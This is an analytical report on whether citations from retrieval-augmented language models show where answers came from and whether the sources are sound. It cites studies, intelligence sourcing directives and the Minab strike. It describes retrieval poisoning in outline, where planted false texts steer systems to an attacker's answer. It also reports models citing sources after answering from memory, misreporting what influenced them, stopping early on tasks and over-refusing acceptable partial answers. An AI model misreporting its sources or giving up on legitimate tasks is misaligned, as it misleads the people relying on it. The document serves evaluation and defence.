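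The developers of the three agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each answer and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct, and not at all on which passage it cites. The training did not make citations harder to move. Only one of the twelve differences from the base model was statistically significant: R-Search did 3 percentage points worse on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches.

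### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan treat a moved citation as a sign of post-rationalisation, but they acknowledge another reading. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage did contain the planted words, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often each reading fits.

The original citation may have been faithful even if the new one is plainly bad. The model could have taken "70 tonnes" from the survey and then chosen the marker by looking for matching words. If only the survey contains those words, the marker will lead to the true source. Planting the words elsewhere can move the marker, but it doesn't show where the number came from.

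A citation that doesn't change is also weak evidence that the answer came from the cited source. A model that answers from memory, and is good at finding the passage that best supports its answer, will keep citing the survey whatever the program adds to other passages. So the 14.0% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of unfaithful citations. It shows how often four words are enough to redirect a marker, which is a good reason not to treat markers as a record of where an answer came from. To find the source of a figure, researchers have to change the figure itself.

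### Changing the value in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with 800 factual questions per model. In the bridge example, their program would replace 70 with 50 in every retrieved passage and ask again. If the model answers 50, it used the passages. If it still answers 70, the number came from memory. The program discards most cases in which the answer gives both values or neither, and all cases in which the question contains the value.

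Among the decided cases, the share that kept the old value ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share rose with model size, reaching 13.3% at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the statements that kept the old value carried a citation, about the same as for other statements. One answer dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages in which the program had changed the date to 1952.

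The rate depends heavily on how far the program moves a date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value | Qwen2.5-14B kept the old value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a date 150 years off is arguably behaving well. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence, and that the smallest change comes closest to a fair test of where an answer came from. An agency would have the same problem if it changed a bridge's rating from 70 tonnes to 7 to test a model.

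An early version of the test also overstated the rates. The program edited the text of each passage but not its title, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still contained the old year. Correcting this reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the value in the passages, added the one it had learned in training, and warned that the source might be wrong. These answers are more useful to a planner than either expected result because they report the survey's value and flag the conflict. Abbas and colleagues count them as following the passages. Excluding them would raise the share of answers that kept the old value from 13.3% to 20.0%.

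The questions were about widely published facts, which affected the results. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value in 13.2% of the cases where it could also answer without any passages, and in 2.9% of the others. A model is therefore less likely to override a survey of minor bridges that was not in its training data than a well-known regulation, because it may have learned an earlier version of the regulation. The test also covers only statements that contain a number.

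### Why the support checkers missed the contradictions

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an entailment model, the usual tool for checking support, could identify statements that came from memory. They paired a statement from memory with one from the passages and measured how often the checker gave the one from memory the lower support score. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect checker would score 1. The main checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did little better.

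The paper calls this failure structural because a model that answers from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. This describes ordinary use well. If the survey's figure is 70 and the model recalls 70, nobody can tell by comparing the two texts whether the model used the survey.

But it doesn't explain this experiment, because the program had removed the old value from every passage, so no cited passage could support an answer that kept it. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 statements from memory cited a passage containing the value they gave, compared with 96.5% of the cited statements that followed the passages. A good support check should have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the checker gave the statements from memory a higher average score, 0.33 against 0.21.

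The experiment shows that these checkers missed a plain conflict between two numbers. An agency can fix that with a better checker, or with a simple program that looks for the number in the cited passage. Either would catch a model that answers 70 from memory when the survey figure is 50. If the survey figure is also 70, comparing the texts can't show whether the model took its answer from the survey or from memory.

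### Context attribution and the cost of false alarms

Another approach, context attribution, estimates how much each part of the supplied text contributed to a model's statement. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) repeatedly removes random parts of the text and records how likely the model still is to produce the original statement. It then fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight.

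Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random removals per statement, and it scored 0.51 on their measure, no better than chance. One reason is that removing a passage makes little difference if another passage also gives the rating. Another is that the model may produce the same number from memory once the passage is gone. ContextCite's developers designed it for a different task, estimating how much a passage adds to the probability of a statement. A passage can add a lot to the probability of a statement that the model would have made anyway.

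The best signal compared the probability of the disputed number with and without the passages, and scored 0.79 on average. Computing it requires the model's probabilities, which suppliers of closed models generally don't provide. It also mostly shows whether the model could have answered from memory, rather than whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could state 220 of the values without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

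Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose that missing a statement from memory does c times as much harm as wrongly flagging a sound one. Each correct flag then prevents c units of harm, and each false flag causes 1. If a share p of the flags is correct (the detector's precision), the average net benefit per flag is pc − (1 − p), which equals p(1 + c) − 1. Flagging is worthwhile only if p is greater than 1/(1 + c).

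The highest precision in the study was 45%, so of 100 flags at best 45 are correct and 55 are false.

- If c = 1, precision has to exceed 50%. The flags save 45 and cost 55, for a net loss of 10.
- If c = 3, precision has to exceed 25%. The flags save 135 and cost 55, for a net gain of 80.

Most of the models fell well short of that best case. At c = 3, flagging reduced total costs by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. For a bridge crossing, c might be 20 or more, so flagging would reduce costs if precision exceeded only about 5%. If 8.2% of statements come from memory, as in the default test of Qwen2.5-7B, flagging every statement would reduce total costs, and the agency would not need a detector.

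### Inside one model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that control whether it adds a citation. They ran the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured the effect on the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. Researchers call this activation patching.

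Many components of the model contributed to its decision to cite. Early ones matched a name in the question with the same name in the document, such as "Uganda" in both "What is the capital of Uganda?" and "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The model's internal state at the answer word ("Kampala") was not one of the strongest influences, as it should have been if the citation depended on having taken the answer from the document. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components they had found, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, but the accuracy of its answers barely changed.

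These results suggest that the model produces the answer and the citation marker by partly separate processes, and that shallow matching guides the marker. That would fit Khan and Bhuyan's finding that a few copied words can redirect a citation. But van Dort and Heuss did not map how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly giving it a single short document.

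### Results on larger models

Khan and Bhuyan tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, as did Abbas and colleagues. The commercial models that agencies use are probably much larger. The rise with model size in the Qwen family is concerning, but nobody can safely extend that trend to models many times larger.

Wallat and colleagues ran the original planting test on Command R+, a larger model with 104 billion parameters that its developer built for RAG. The model cited the doctored passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer already cited it for something else. These percentages leave out the roughly one-third of cases in which the original statement did not reappear, and the test had no control run. The results show that a large model's citations can also move to a doctored passage, but the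 percentages aren't comparable with Khan and Bhuyan's.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarise documents, some of which contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models summarised contradicting documents faithfully less often than agreeing ones. The gap was 7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many of the contradicting documents contained health misinformation or social bias, and Claude often refused openly instead of altering the claim. The gap largely disappeared on subjects where the models had no firm view, so it may be small for a document about an obscure bridge.

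Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, told eleven leading models to end each answer by naming any supplied information it depended on. The information was a user's suggestion, not a retrieved passage. Nine models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases in which the suggestion had made no difference. An agency therefore can't establish where an answer came from by asking the model. However, Zhou and colleagues trained small open models on examples of what had and had not changed their answers, which raised accuracy to between 85% and 90%, where guessing would give 50%.

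### Whether the source's influence matters

The main objection to premise 3 is that an accurate source establishes the figure, however the model arrived at it. Worledge and colleagues come close to this objection when they discuss fact-checking. They argue that one supporting source is enough to accept a statement as true if the sources are current, trustworthy and consistent with each other.

Suppose engineers lowered the rating from 70 tonnes to 50 yesterday, and the survey in the library already shows the change. A model that takes its figures from the passages will answer 50, while one that relies on memory will still answer 70. Two days ago both answered 70, cited the survey and passed every support check, so the headquarters could not have worked out which model it had from a perfect record of supported citations. A reader who opens the survey will catch the error, but a headquarters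 that has stopped checking after months of good results will miss it.

The error is harder to catch if last year's survey is still in the library. A model that has memorised the 70-tonne figure may cite the old survey because the figures match, and a reader who follows the citation will find 70 tonnes in a genuine document. A model that has memorised nothing about the bridge could make the same mistake, but it would not have this bias towards the old survey.

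An agency can test whether answers come from the sources they cite, even without access to the model's internals. It can copy its library, change the figures in every passage and title of the copy by plausible amounts, and ask the same questions again using the copy. The share of answers that keep the old figures shows how often the system would ignore a correction.

Post-rationalisation also affects how much a matching source proves, because a match is weaker evidence if the model picked the passage for matching its answer. Zhou and colleagues note that if a model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion, its answer independently corroborates the suggestion. By that reasoning, a figure of 70 from the model's memory and the same figure in a survey could be two pieces of evidence, which seems to favour the objector. But the remembered figure may come from an earlier copy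 of the same survey.

Suppose the remembered figure is right 80% of the time. An officer checks it only against the current survey, where she finds the same figure 95% of the time if it is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. A match then leaves a 0.5% chance of error. A model that searches eight passages for anything that agrees might also find a match 95% of the time when the figure is right. But because some passages come from old surveys or describe other bridges of the same name, it might find one 30% of the time when the figure is wrong. Its citation would look the same as the officer's, but a match would leave a 7% chance of error, about 14 times as high.

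The objector is right about any single statement that someone will look up in an authoritative source before acting on it. A planner who reads the current row for this bridge, a recruiter who opens the waiver rule, and an editor who checks every reference in a draft can all ignore where the model got its answer.

Premise 3 matters when people rely on more than they have checked. A headquarters that approves a system after checking a sample of its answers needs to know that later answers will also follow the sources. An intelligence analyst who treats a model's answer and the report it cites as two sources has counted one report twice if the answer came from that report. If an office refuses a benefit because a model recalled an old residence rule, but the refusal letter cites the current one, the claimant will appeal against a reason that played no part in the decision.

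## Whether the source is accurate and current

A model that takes every figure from the passages it is given will repeat any errors in them. If the survey rates a bridge at 70 tonnes but the bridge can bear only 50, the model will answer 70 and cite the right row of the table. Its answer will pass every check that the source exists, supports the answer and influenced it. Testing premise 4 of the citation argument, that the source is accurate and current, therefore requires evidence from outside both the answer and the document it cites.

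### Five ways a source can fail

| Property | Meaning | A source that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The document comes from the people named on it | A forger put the engineers' letterhead on a survey they never made |
| Authority | The author is competent and entitled to make the statement | A haulier's genuine note reports that his loaded lorry crossed safely |
| Accuracy | The statement was right when the author made it | The engineers' own survey gives 70 because the compiler misread a handwritten 50 |
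| Currency | The statement is still right | The engineers rated the bridge correctly, and a flood then damaged a pier |
| Independence | The source doesn't share an origin with the others cited beside it | Two surveys agree on 70 because one copied the other |

Each fault needs its own check. The headquarters can confirm that a document is authentic by checking its register, and that it is authoritative by knowing which office rates bridges. Someone has to go back to the engineer's notes to test its accuracy. Those notes are out of date after the flood, so someone also has to inspect the bridge.

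An approved library mainly helps establish a document's authenticity and authority. The staff who admit a document can confirm who wrote it and whether the writer was entitled to do so, but they can rarely inspect what it describes. When a supplier promises answers from trusted data, the buyer should ask which of the five properties anyone has verified.

Dates can mislead as well. A survey published in 2026 and uploaded last week may contain a rating from a 2014 inspection. Software that ranks the newest files first will place it above a 2022 survey that included a new inspection.

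### The Admiralty scale

Intelligence services dealt with unreliable sources long before they had language models. Many, including those of NATO countries, grade reports with a two-part code named after the British Admiralty. A letter rates the source's reliability, and a number rates the credibility of each piece of information.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
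|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging | 6 | No basis for judging |

F and 6 mean that the officer doesn't know, so they are not the worst grades. They are the right starting point for a haulier nobody has dealt with before. The source and the information are graded separately because a known liar can pass on something that others confirm (E1), and good engineers can report a rating that contradicts the visible state of the bridge (B5).

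The code doesn't record how old the information is. The survey may have deserved A1 when the engineers issued it, but it will keep that grade after the flood unless someone changes it. Grade 1 also depends on the confirming sources being independent, so an officer who doesn't know that the second survey copied the first will award it by mistake.

### Directive 206 and AI-generated material

Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires US intelligence agencies to describe their sources in words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the directive to the agencies it oversees. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source, and the endnote should lead to the most original source that presents the information in usable form.

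Analysts must also supply a source descriptor, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality, when it bears on a particular judgement. They must write one too when the information is much older than the publication containing it, which would include the 2014 inspection in the 2026 survey. The descriptor can cover the source's age, whether it is still current, its access to the facts, possible bias, expertise, and any risk of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement in which the analyst assesses the sources together and explains which ones corroborate or contradict each other.

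The directive's current version dates from 22 January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still included it in July 2026, with a notice that the community's policies were under review. The directive applies only to types of written analysis on ODNI's central list. In a crisis, an agency can issue a product without full sourcing and add the rest within 30 days. A chatbot's reply to a planner is unlikely to be a listed type, but an analyst who used the reply in a listed product would have to cite it.

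ODNI revised its companion standard on citation, ICS 206-01, in December 2024. According to Pangea Research, the revision introduced the first rules for citing AI, and analysts must now describe an AI tool in enough detail for readers to judge what it contributed. Federal News Network reports that ODNI also tells agencies in the standard to limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, on the website of the software company Babel Street, reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names the platform and quotes the prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader can see how the analyst obtained the text, but not whether anyone checked it against the magazine.

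A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires AI systems to let staff follow Directive 206 where relevant. It also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Such a label gives readers a reason to check the data. It also lets document library software rank an AI-written summary below the reports it summarises.

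### What a bare citation leaves out

A typical marker in a chatbot's answer opens something like this:

"Route survey, northern district, 2026, page 12."

An analyst following Directive 206 might add:

"District engineers compiled this survey. The rating comes from a 2014 inspection, and the 2023 and 2025 surveys repeat it. Nobody has inspected the piers since the March flood."

Both lead to the same table row, but a planner who reads the second will call the engineers before sending a convoy. If the citations were only numbers, the engineers' survey might be [2] and the haulier's note [3], and the planner couldn't tell from the screen which was which.

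Software can supply part of the missing description if the library stores the inspection date, the responsible office and the origin of each figure in separate fields. A model could also write descriptors, but if it has only the survey to work from, they can't include the flood.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The official US target database still listed the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The record was genuine, and investigators could trace it to the responsible agency, but it was years out of date.

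Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed officials on condition of anonymity. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's June findings in *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* and the September findings in *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school stood on land that had once belonged to the military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

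In 2019 an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database. The notes never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several times in the following years without updating the database. The Los Angeles Times also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

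The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement is years late, and Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 still describes MIDB as the authoritative source. Software instructed to use the most authoritative source would therefore have used the wrong entry in MIDB instead of the correct information, which was in a tool with no official standing.

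A database can go out of date quickly even if little changes each year. If 3% of sites change their use each year and nobody updates the database, 26% of entries will be wrong after ten years and 46% after twenty. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, updating the critical target data took more than a year.

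People had further chances to catch the error before the strike. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said the pace left little time to finalise them. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

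Accounts of what went wrong differ in emphasis:

- In June, former senior intelligence officials pointed to long-standing gaps in how the Pentagon maintains target data, including old entries and databases with no link between them.
- In September, officials involved in the inquiry added that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data inputs for planning and targeting. Some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it is not clear why.
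- Palantir, which makes Maven, said that neither the underlying data nor the job of finding faults in the intelligence is its responsibility. It also said that no evidence points to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government retains primary responsibility for the data.

These accounts are largely compatible. A stale record would explain why the classification was wrong, and a mistaken belief about Maven would help explain why nobody questioned it. The New Indian Express (2026) rightly stresses that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. The site went into Maven with its old classification, later appeared among the recommended targets for the first day, and then went through human review. Minab is evidence about premise 4, the quality of the underlying record, but it does not test an AI system that cites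 its sources.

According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has already caught some. Nobody can say how well it works without knowing how many inconsistencies it missed. A simpler precaution would be to give each entry a date by which someone must verify it again, and to have the software warn every user once that date has passed. Someone who corrects an entry also has to find the plans that relied on the old one.

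The Pentagon had not released the inquiry report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, although other officials had described it as nearly complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. In September, United Nations investigators concluded that the US had not met its obligation to take every feasible step to check the target.

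The death toll also remains uncertain. Bloomberg's September account gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while its June account gives nearly 200 dead, including an estimated 120 children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gives 168 civilians. In March, ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers. Since 168 is the total in Press TV's report but the number of students in ARY News' report, one outlet may have repeated the figure with the wrong label.

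### Several citations with one origin

Circular reporting occurs when one piece of information reaches a reader by several routes and appears to confirm itself. It makes the reader too confident even if every document is authentic.

An answer that cites three surveys of a bridge looks the same whether the surveyors rated it independently or two of them copied the first. Suppose surveyors get one bridge rating in 20 wrong. If the three worked independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000, and the chance that they agree on the same wrong rating is even smaller. If the second and third copied the first, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 20.

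Coverage of the Minab inquiry shows how several citations can rest on one source. A chatbot asked whether reliance on AI contributed to the strike could cite the Los Angeles Times, The Straits Times, The New Indian Express and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. All four rely on Bloomberg's interviews for that point. Bloomberg spoke to more than one official, so the claim doesn't depend on one person's word, but three of the four citations add no evidence for it.

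A claim can also change when it is repeated. ARY News opened its March story by reporting that the Pentagon had "accepted responsibility". Its source was a New York Times report on a preliminary internal finding, and six months later the US still had not publicly accepted responsibility. A system that retrieved only the ARY News story could make a false statement and cite a real article that fully supported it.

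Retrieval software can make it easier to mistake several versions of one story for independent sources. The versions will match a question about equally well, so they may take up most of the search results. The model may then write that multiple sources confirm the claim, with a citation for each. Developers can remove word-for-word copies automatically, but paraphrases and translations are harder to detect.

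The remedy is to count origins instead of documents. According to Pangea Research, ICS 206-01 requires analysts who obtain data from an intermediary to identify who created it, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. A library could record the same details for every document and show "three documents, one origin" beside the answer. Where nobody recorded the origin, a shared oddity is a useful clue. Three surveys that misspell the bridge's name in the same way probably come from the same source.

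### False material placed for retrieval

An adversary can also put false documents where a system is likely to find them. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish the same material in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about 33% of their answers.

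Other researchers dispute how typical that figure is. Later in 2025, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a small test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed.

Part of the difference comes from the questions. NewsGuard uses neutral questions, questions that assume the false claim is true, and requests from someone who wants to spread it. Its 33% therefore comes from a mix of prompts that ordinary users would not produce. Developers have also updated their chatbots since both tests, so neither figure is a good estimate of the rate today.

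Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references mostly to data voids, subjects on which little reliable material exists, rather than to a successful campaign to influence the models. This distinction matters less to a planner than to someone assigning blame. There may be only one page on the load limit of a minor bridge abroad, and an adversary who expects a convoy to cross that bridge has a reason to write it.

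A closed library excludes the open web from the search, but false material can still enter through a captured document, a contractor's report or a saved web page. In research published in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each chosen question to a collection of millions, and the systems they tested gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. They wrote the texts for those particular questions, so the result applies to targeted attacks and not to stray misinformation. It also shows that a large library of genuine documents offers little protection by itself, because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns.

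Checking one source against another is the natural defence, but it requires sources that an adversary doesn't control. Some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps will flag errors like the one at Minab. A public map might well have identified the school. But outsiders can edit some public maps, and an adversary could label a barracks as a school as easily as publish a false load rating. When sources disagree, a person should therefore check current imagery, and the software shouldn't change the record automatically.

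## From supported statements to a sound conclusion

Suppose every source behind an answer is genuine, accurate and current, and every statement reports its source correctly. The recommendation can still be wrong. Premise 5 of the citation argument requires the cited statements to be enough, taken together, to justify the conclusion. This invented brief fails that requirement:

> The northern bridge can carry convoys of vehicles weighing up to 70 tonnes each [1]. Engineers inspected it last week and found no damage [2]. Each of our vehicles weighs 62 tonnes with fuel and ammunition [3]. The northern route is 40 kilometres shorter than the southern one [4]. We recommend sending the convoy north.

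All four statements are true, and the bridge will hold. But rain has undermined the approach road, which can now bear only 30 tonnes, and the brief doesn't mention the road. A checker that works sentence by sentence will pass the whole brief, because it checks only what the brief says. Perfect citation recall and precision would not reveal the omission either. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) explains that sufficiency can be treated as a property of the whole set of evidence, and that scoring passages one at a time doesn't reveal a missing step or an unresolved conflict.

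Four kinds of gap can open between supported statements and a sound conclusion.

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted evidence | The library contains a report giving the road's 30-tonne limit, and the brief leaves it out |
| Conflicting sources reported as one view | Two engineers disagree about the bridge, and the brief cites only the one who gives 70 tonnes |
| An inference that no source makes | "The road will be dry by Friday", citing a table of past rainfall |
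| A claim of absence | "There are no reports of mines on the route", citing one patrol's report |

### Omitted evidence

The simplest reason for an omission is that the search didn't return the document. The planner asked about a bridge, and the road report may not use that word. *CoverageBench* (2026) points out that if retrieval misses a fact, the model cannot include it.

Systems that run many searches also miss things. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 900 tasks, many of which required a complete list of answers. The best agent, Google's Gemini Deep Research, returned exactly the right answers in 66% of tasks. In another 10% it found all of them but added wrong ones, and in the remaining 24% or so it missed at least one. Some agents stopped too soon. On one task, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, reported that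 it couldn't open the file, and stopped. The study comes from Google, and suppliers have released stronger models since January.

Searches of the scientific literature produce much lower figures. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep-research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited, and the best of three newer agents found 25%. Agents also find a smaller share when more papers are relevant. The strongest agent in *ScholarQuest* (2026) found 41% of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25 of them, but 28% when there were more than 150. Agents may do better in a headquarters' library, which is far smaller than the scientific literature. Experts also disagree about which papers to cite, whereas the road report is clearly relevant.

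Models also leave out evidence they already have. The search software in *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) placed 70% of the wanted papers among its first hundred results, but two agents kept only 57% and 48% of those near the top of their own rankings. *APTInvestBench* (2026) had eleven models investigate cyber intrusions, first with full records and then with reduced ones. With the reduced records, their reports no longer cited enough evidence for some of the attacker's actions. In 27% of those cases, the model's searches had returned complete evidence that the report did not cite. The figure was 56% when the records were reduced in a different way. Better search software would therefore solve only part of an agency's problem.

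Access rules can also hide the decisive document. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of a company considering an acquisition. The documents open to the user support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex reveals an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. A system can follow every access rule, cite the visible documents accurately and still recommend the purchase. In defence, the restricted document might be an intelligence report that the bridge is mined.

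Most of the models Tallam tested detected such gaps. In 21 acquisition tasks with material evidence missing, Claude Haiku gave a complete-looking answer without a correct warning in 29% and GPT-4o in 5%, while the other three models never did. None of the five did so in a second set of tasks about compliance audits. But each task included only a handful of invented documents, and in the acquisition example one of them stated that restricted material was excluded. A real library may contain no such clue that a document is hidden. Caution can also go too far, since in a third set Haiku refused to answer in 21% of the cases where a partial answer was acceptable. Tallam, who works for the software company Kamiwaza AI, describes the model results as preliminary.

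### Conflicting sources reported as one view

How a system should report a disagreement depends on its cause. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) distinguishes conflicts caused by an outdated source from differences of opinion. The answer should follow the recent source in the first case and present all the authoritative views neutrally in the second. For example, if a survey rates the bridge at 70 tonnes and a later inspection rates it at 50, the planner needs the later figure. But if two engineers reached those figures in the same week, she needs both, and a system that cites only the engineer who said 70 conceals the disagreement even though its citation is accurate.

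Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured one-sidedness in their August 2025 audit, using 168 questions about contested public debates. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against the position in the question, which is a lenient standard. Even so, the share of one-sided answers in deep-research mode ranged from 55% for GPT-5 to 95% for Copilot. GPT-5 also had the best-supported statements of the products they tested, so an answer can be well sourced and still give only one side.

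Many of the questions were loaded, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A person might also answer that question by listing only the reasons why not, so the test partly measures how literally a system takes its instructions. But officers ask loaded questions too, such as why the northern route is better. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show GPT-5 giving a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of the same question. A planner can guard against this by also asking for the case for the southern route and comparing the sources.

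An agency can also test whether an instruction makes a model more likely to report conflicting evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026) has models write reports from a set of documents under two instructions, one plain and one asking for caution and for any conflicting viewpoints. A headquarters could do the same with surveys it knows to have conflicting findings, and count how many reports mention the conflict under each instruction.

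### Inferences that no source makes

A forecast, a ranking or a claim about causes usually goes beyond the documents it is based on. A rainfall table doesn't show when the road will dry. Two route surveys don't determine which route is better, because that depends on how the commander weighs speed against risk. An inspection report may record a crack and the passage of a heavy convoy without showing that the convoy caused it.

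The system can reasonably draw inferences, because the planner asked for a recommendation, and a brief that only repeated its sources would leave her to work one out herself. But attaching a citation marker to an inference misleads readers, who will assume that the source contains it.

Models seem to do worse at this kind of work than at sorting or finding documents. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey, describes a test called CyberThreat-Eval that is based on analysts' workflow. The models were adequate at deciding which of 488 articles were relevant, but did worse when they had to search further and draft a report. None met the analysts' standard for complex attribution (working out who was behind an attack). The test came from a single organisation and included models of the GPT-4 generation, so its results are weak evidence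 about current ones.

### Claims of absence

"There are no reports of mines on the route" is a statement about every report, so a citation to one patrol's report can't support it. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, set out when a missing fact justifies a "no". A "no" requires evidence that covers everything the question asks about and is complete for everything it covers. Otherwise the correct answer is "unknown".

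Applied to the mines, the same silence can mean different things:

- A complete register of mine reports for the whole district, up to this morning, contains none for the route. The planner can write that there are no reports.
- The register is complete but covers only the first half of the route. The second half is unknown.
- The eight passages that best match the question mention no mines. The whole route is unknown, because a ninth passage might mention them.

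Even in the first case, an absence of reports doesn't prove an absence of mines.

Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of examples in which the question and the listed facts stayed the same and only the coverage changed. They tested three fairly small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5). With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where the correct answer was "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to between 12% and 28%.

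The models still did badly when only the type of source showed that a list was incomplete. Min and colleagues also used real conference proceedings, asking whether a phrase appeared in any title across two collections. Given the rule and asked to reason, the models correctly answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time when they had a complete list of only one collection. When they had an incomplete selection from both, Qwen gave that answer 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%. Larger models may do better, but retrieval-augmented generation normally gives a model an incomplete selection like this.

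Documents offer little help in supporting a claim of absence, because people mostly write down what they know. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examined what systems retrieved for unanswerable questions and found that only 13% to 22% of the documents contained negative evidence. A system would support such a claim better by searching a complete register and reporting what it searched, over what period, and with what result.

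### What Directive 203 requires

US intelligence agencies have rules for most of these gaps. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), is the companion to the sourcing rules in Directive 206. According to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the intelligence community's website, the standards date from 2007 and the Director of National Intelligence approved them again in June 2023. Directive 203 requires analysts to use all relevant information available and asks analytic offices to identify critical gaps in that information. Analytic products must also acknowledge significant contrary information, which would include the engineer's figure of 50 tonnes.

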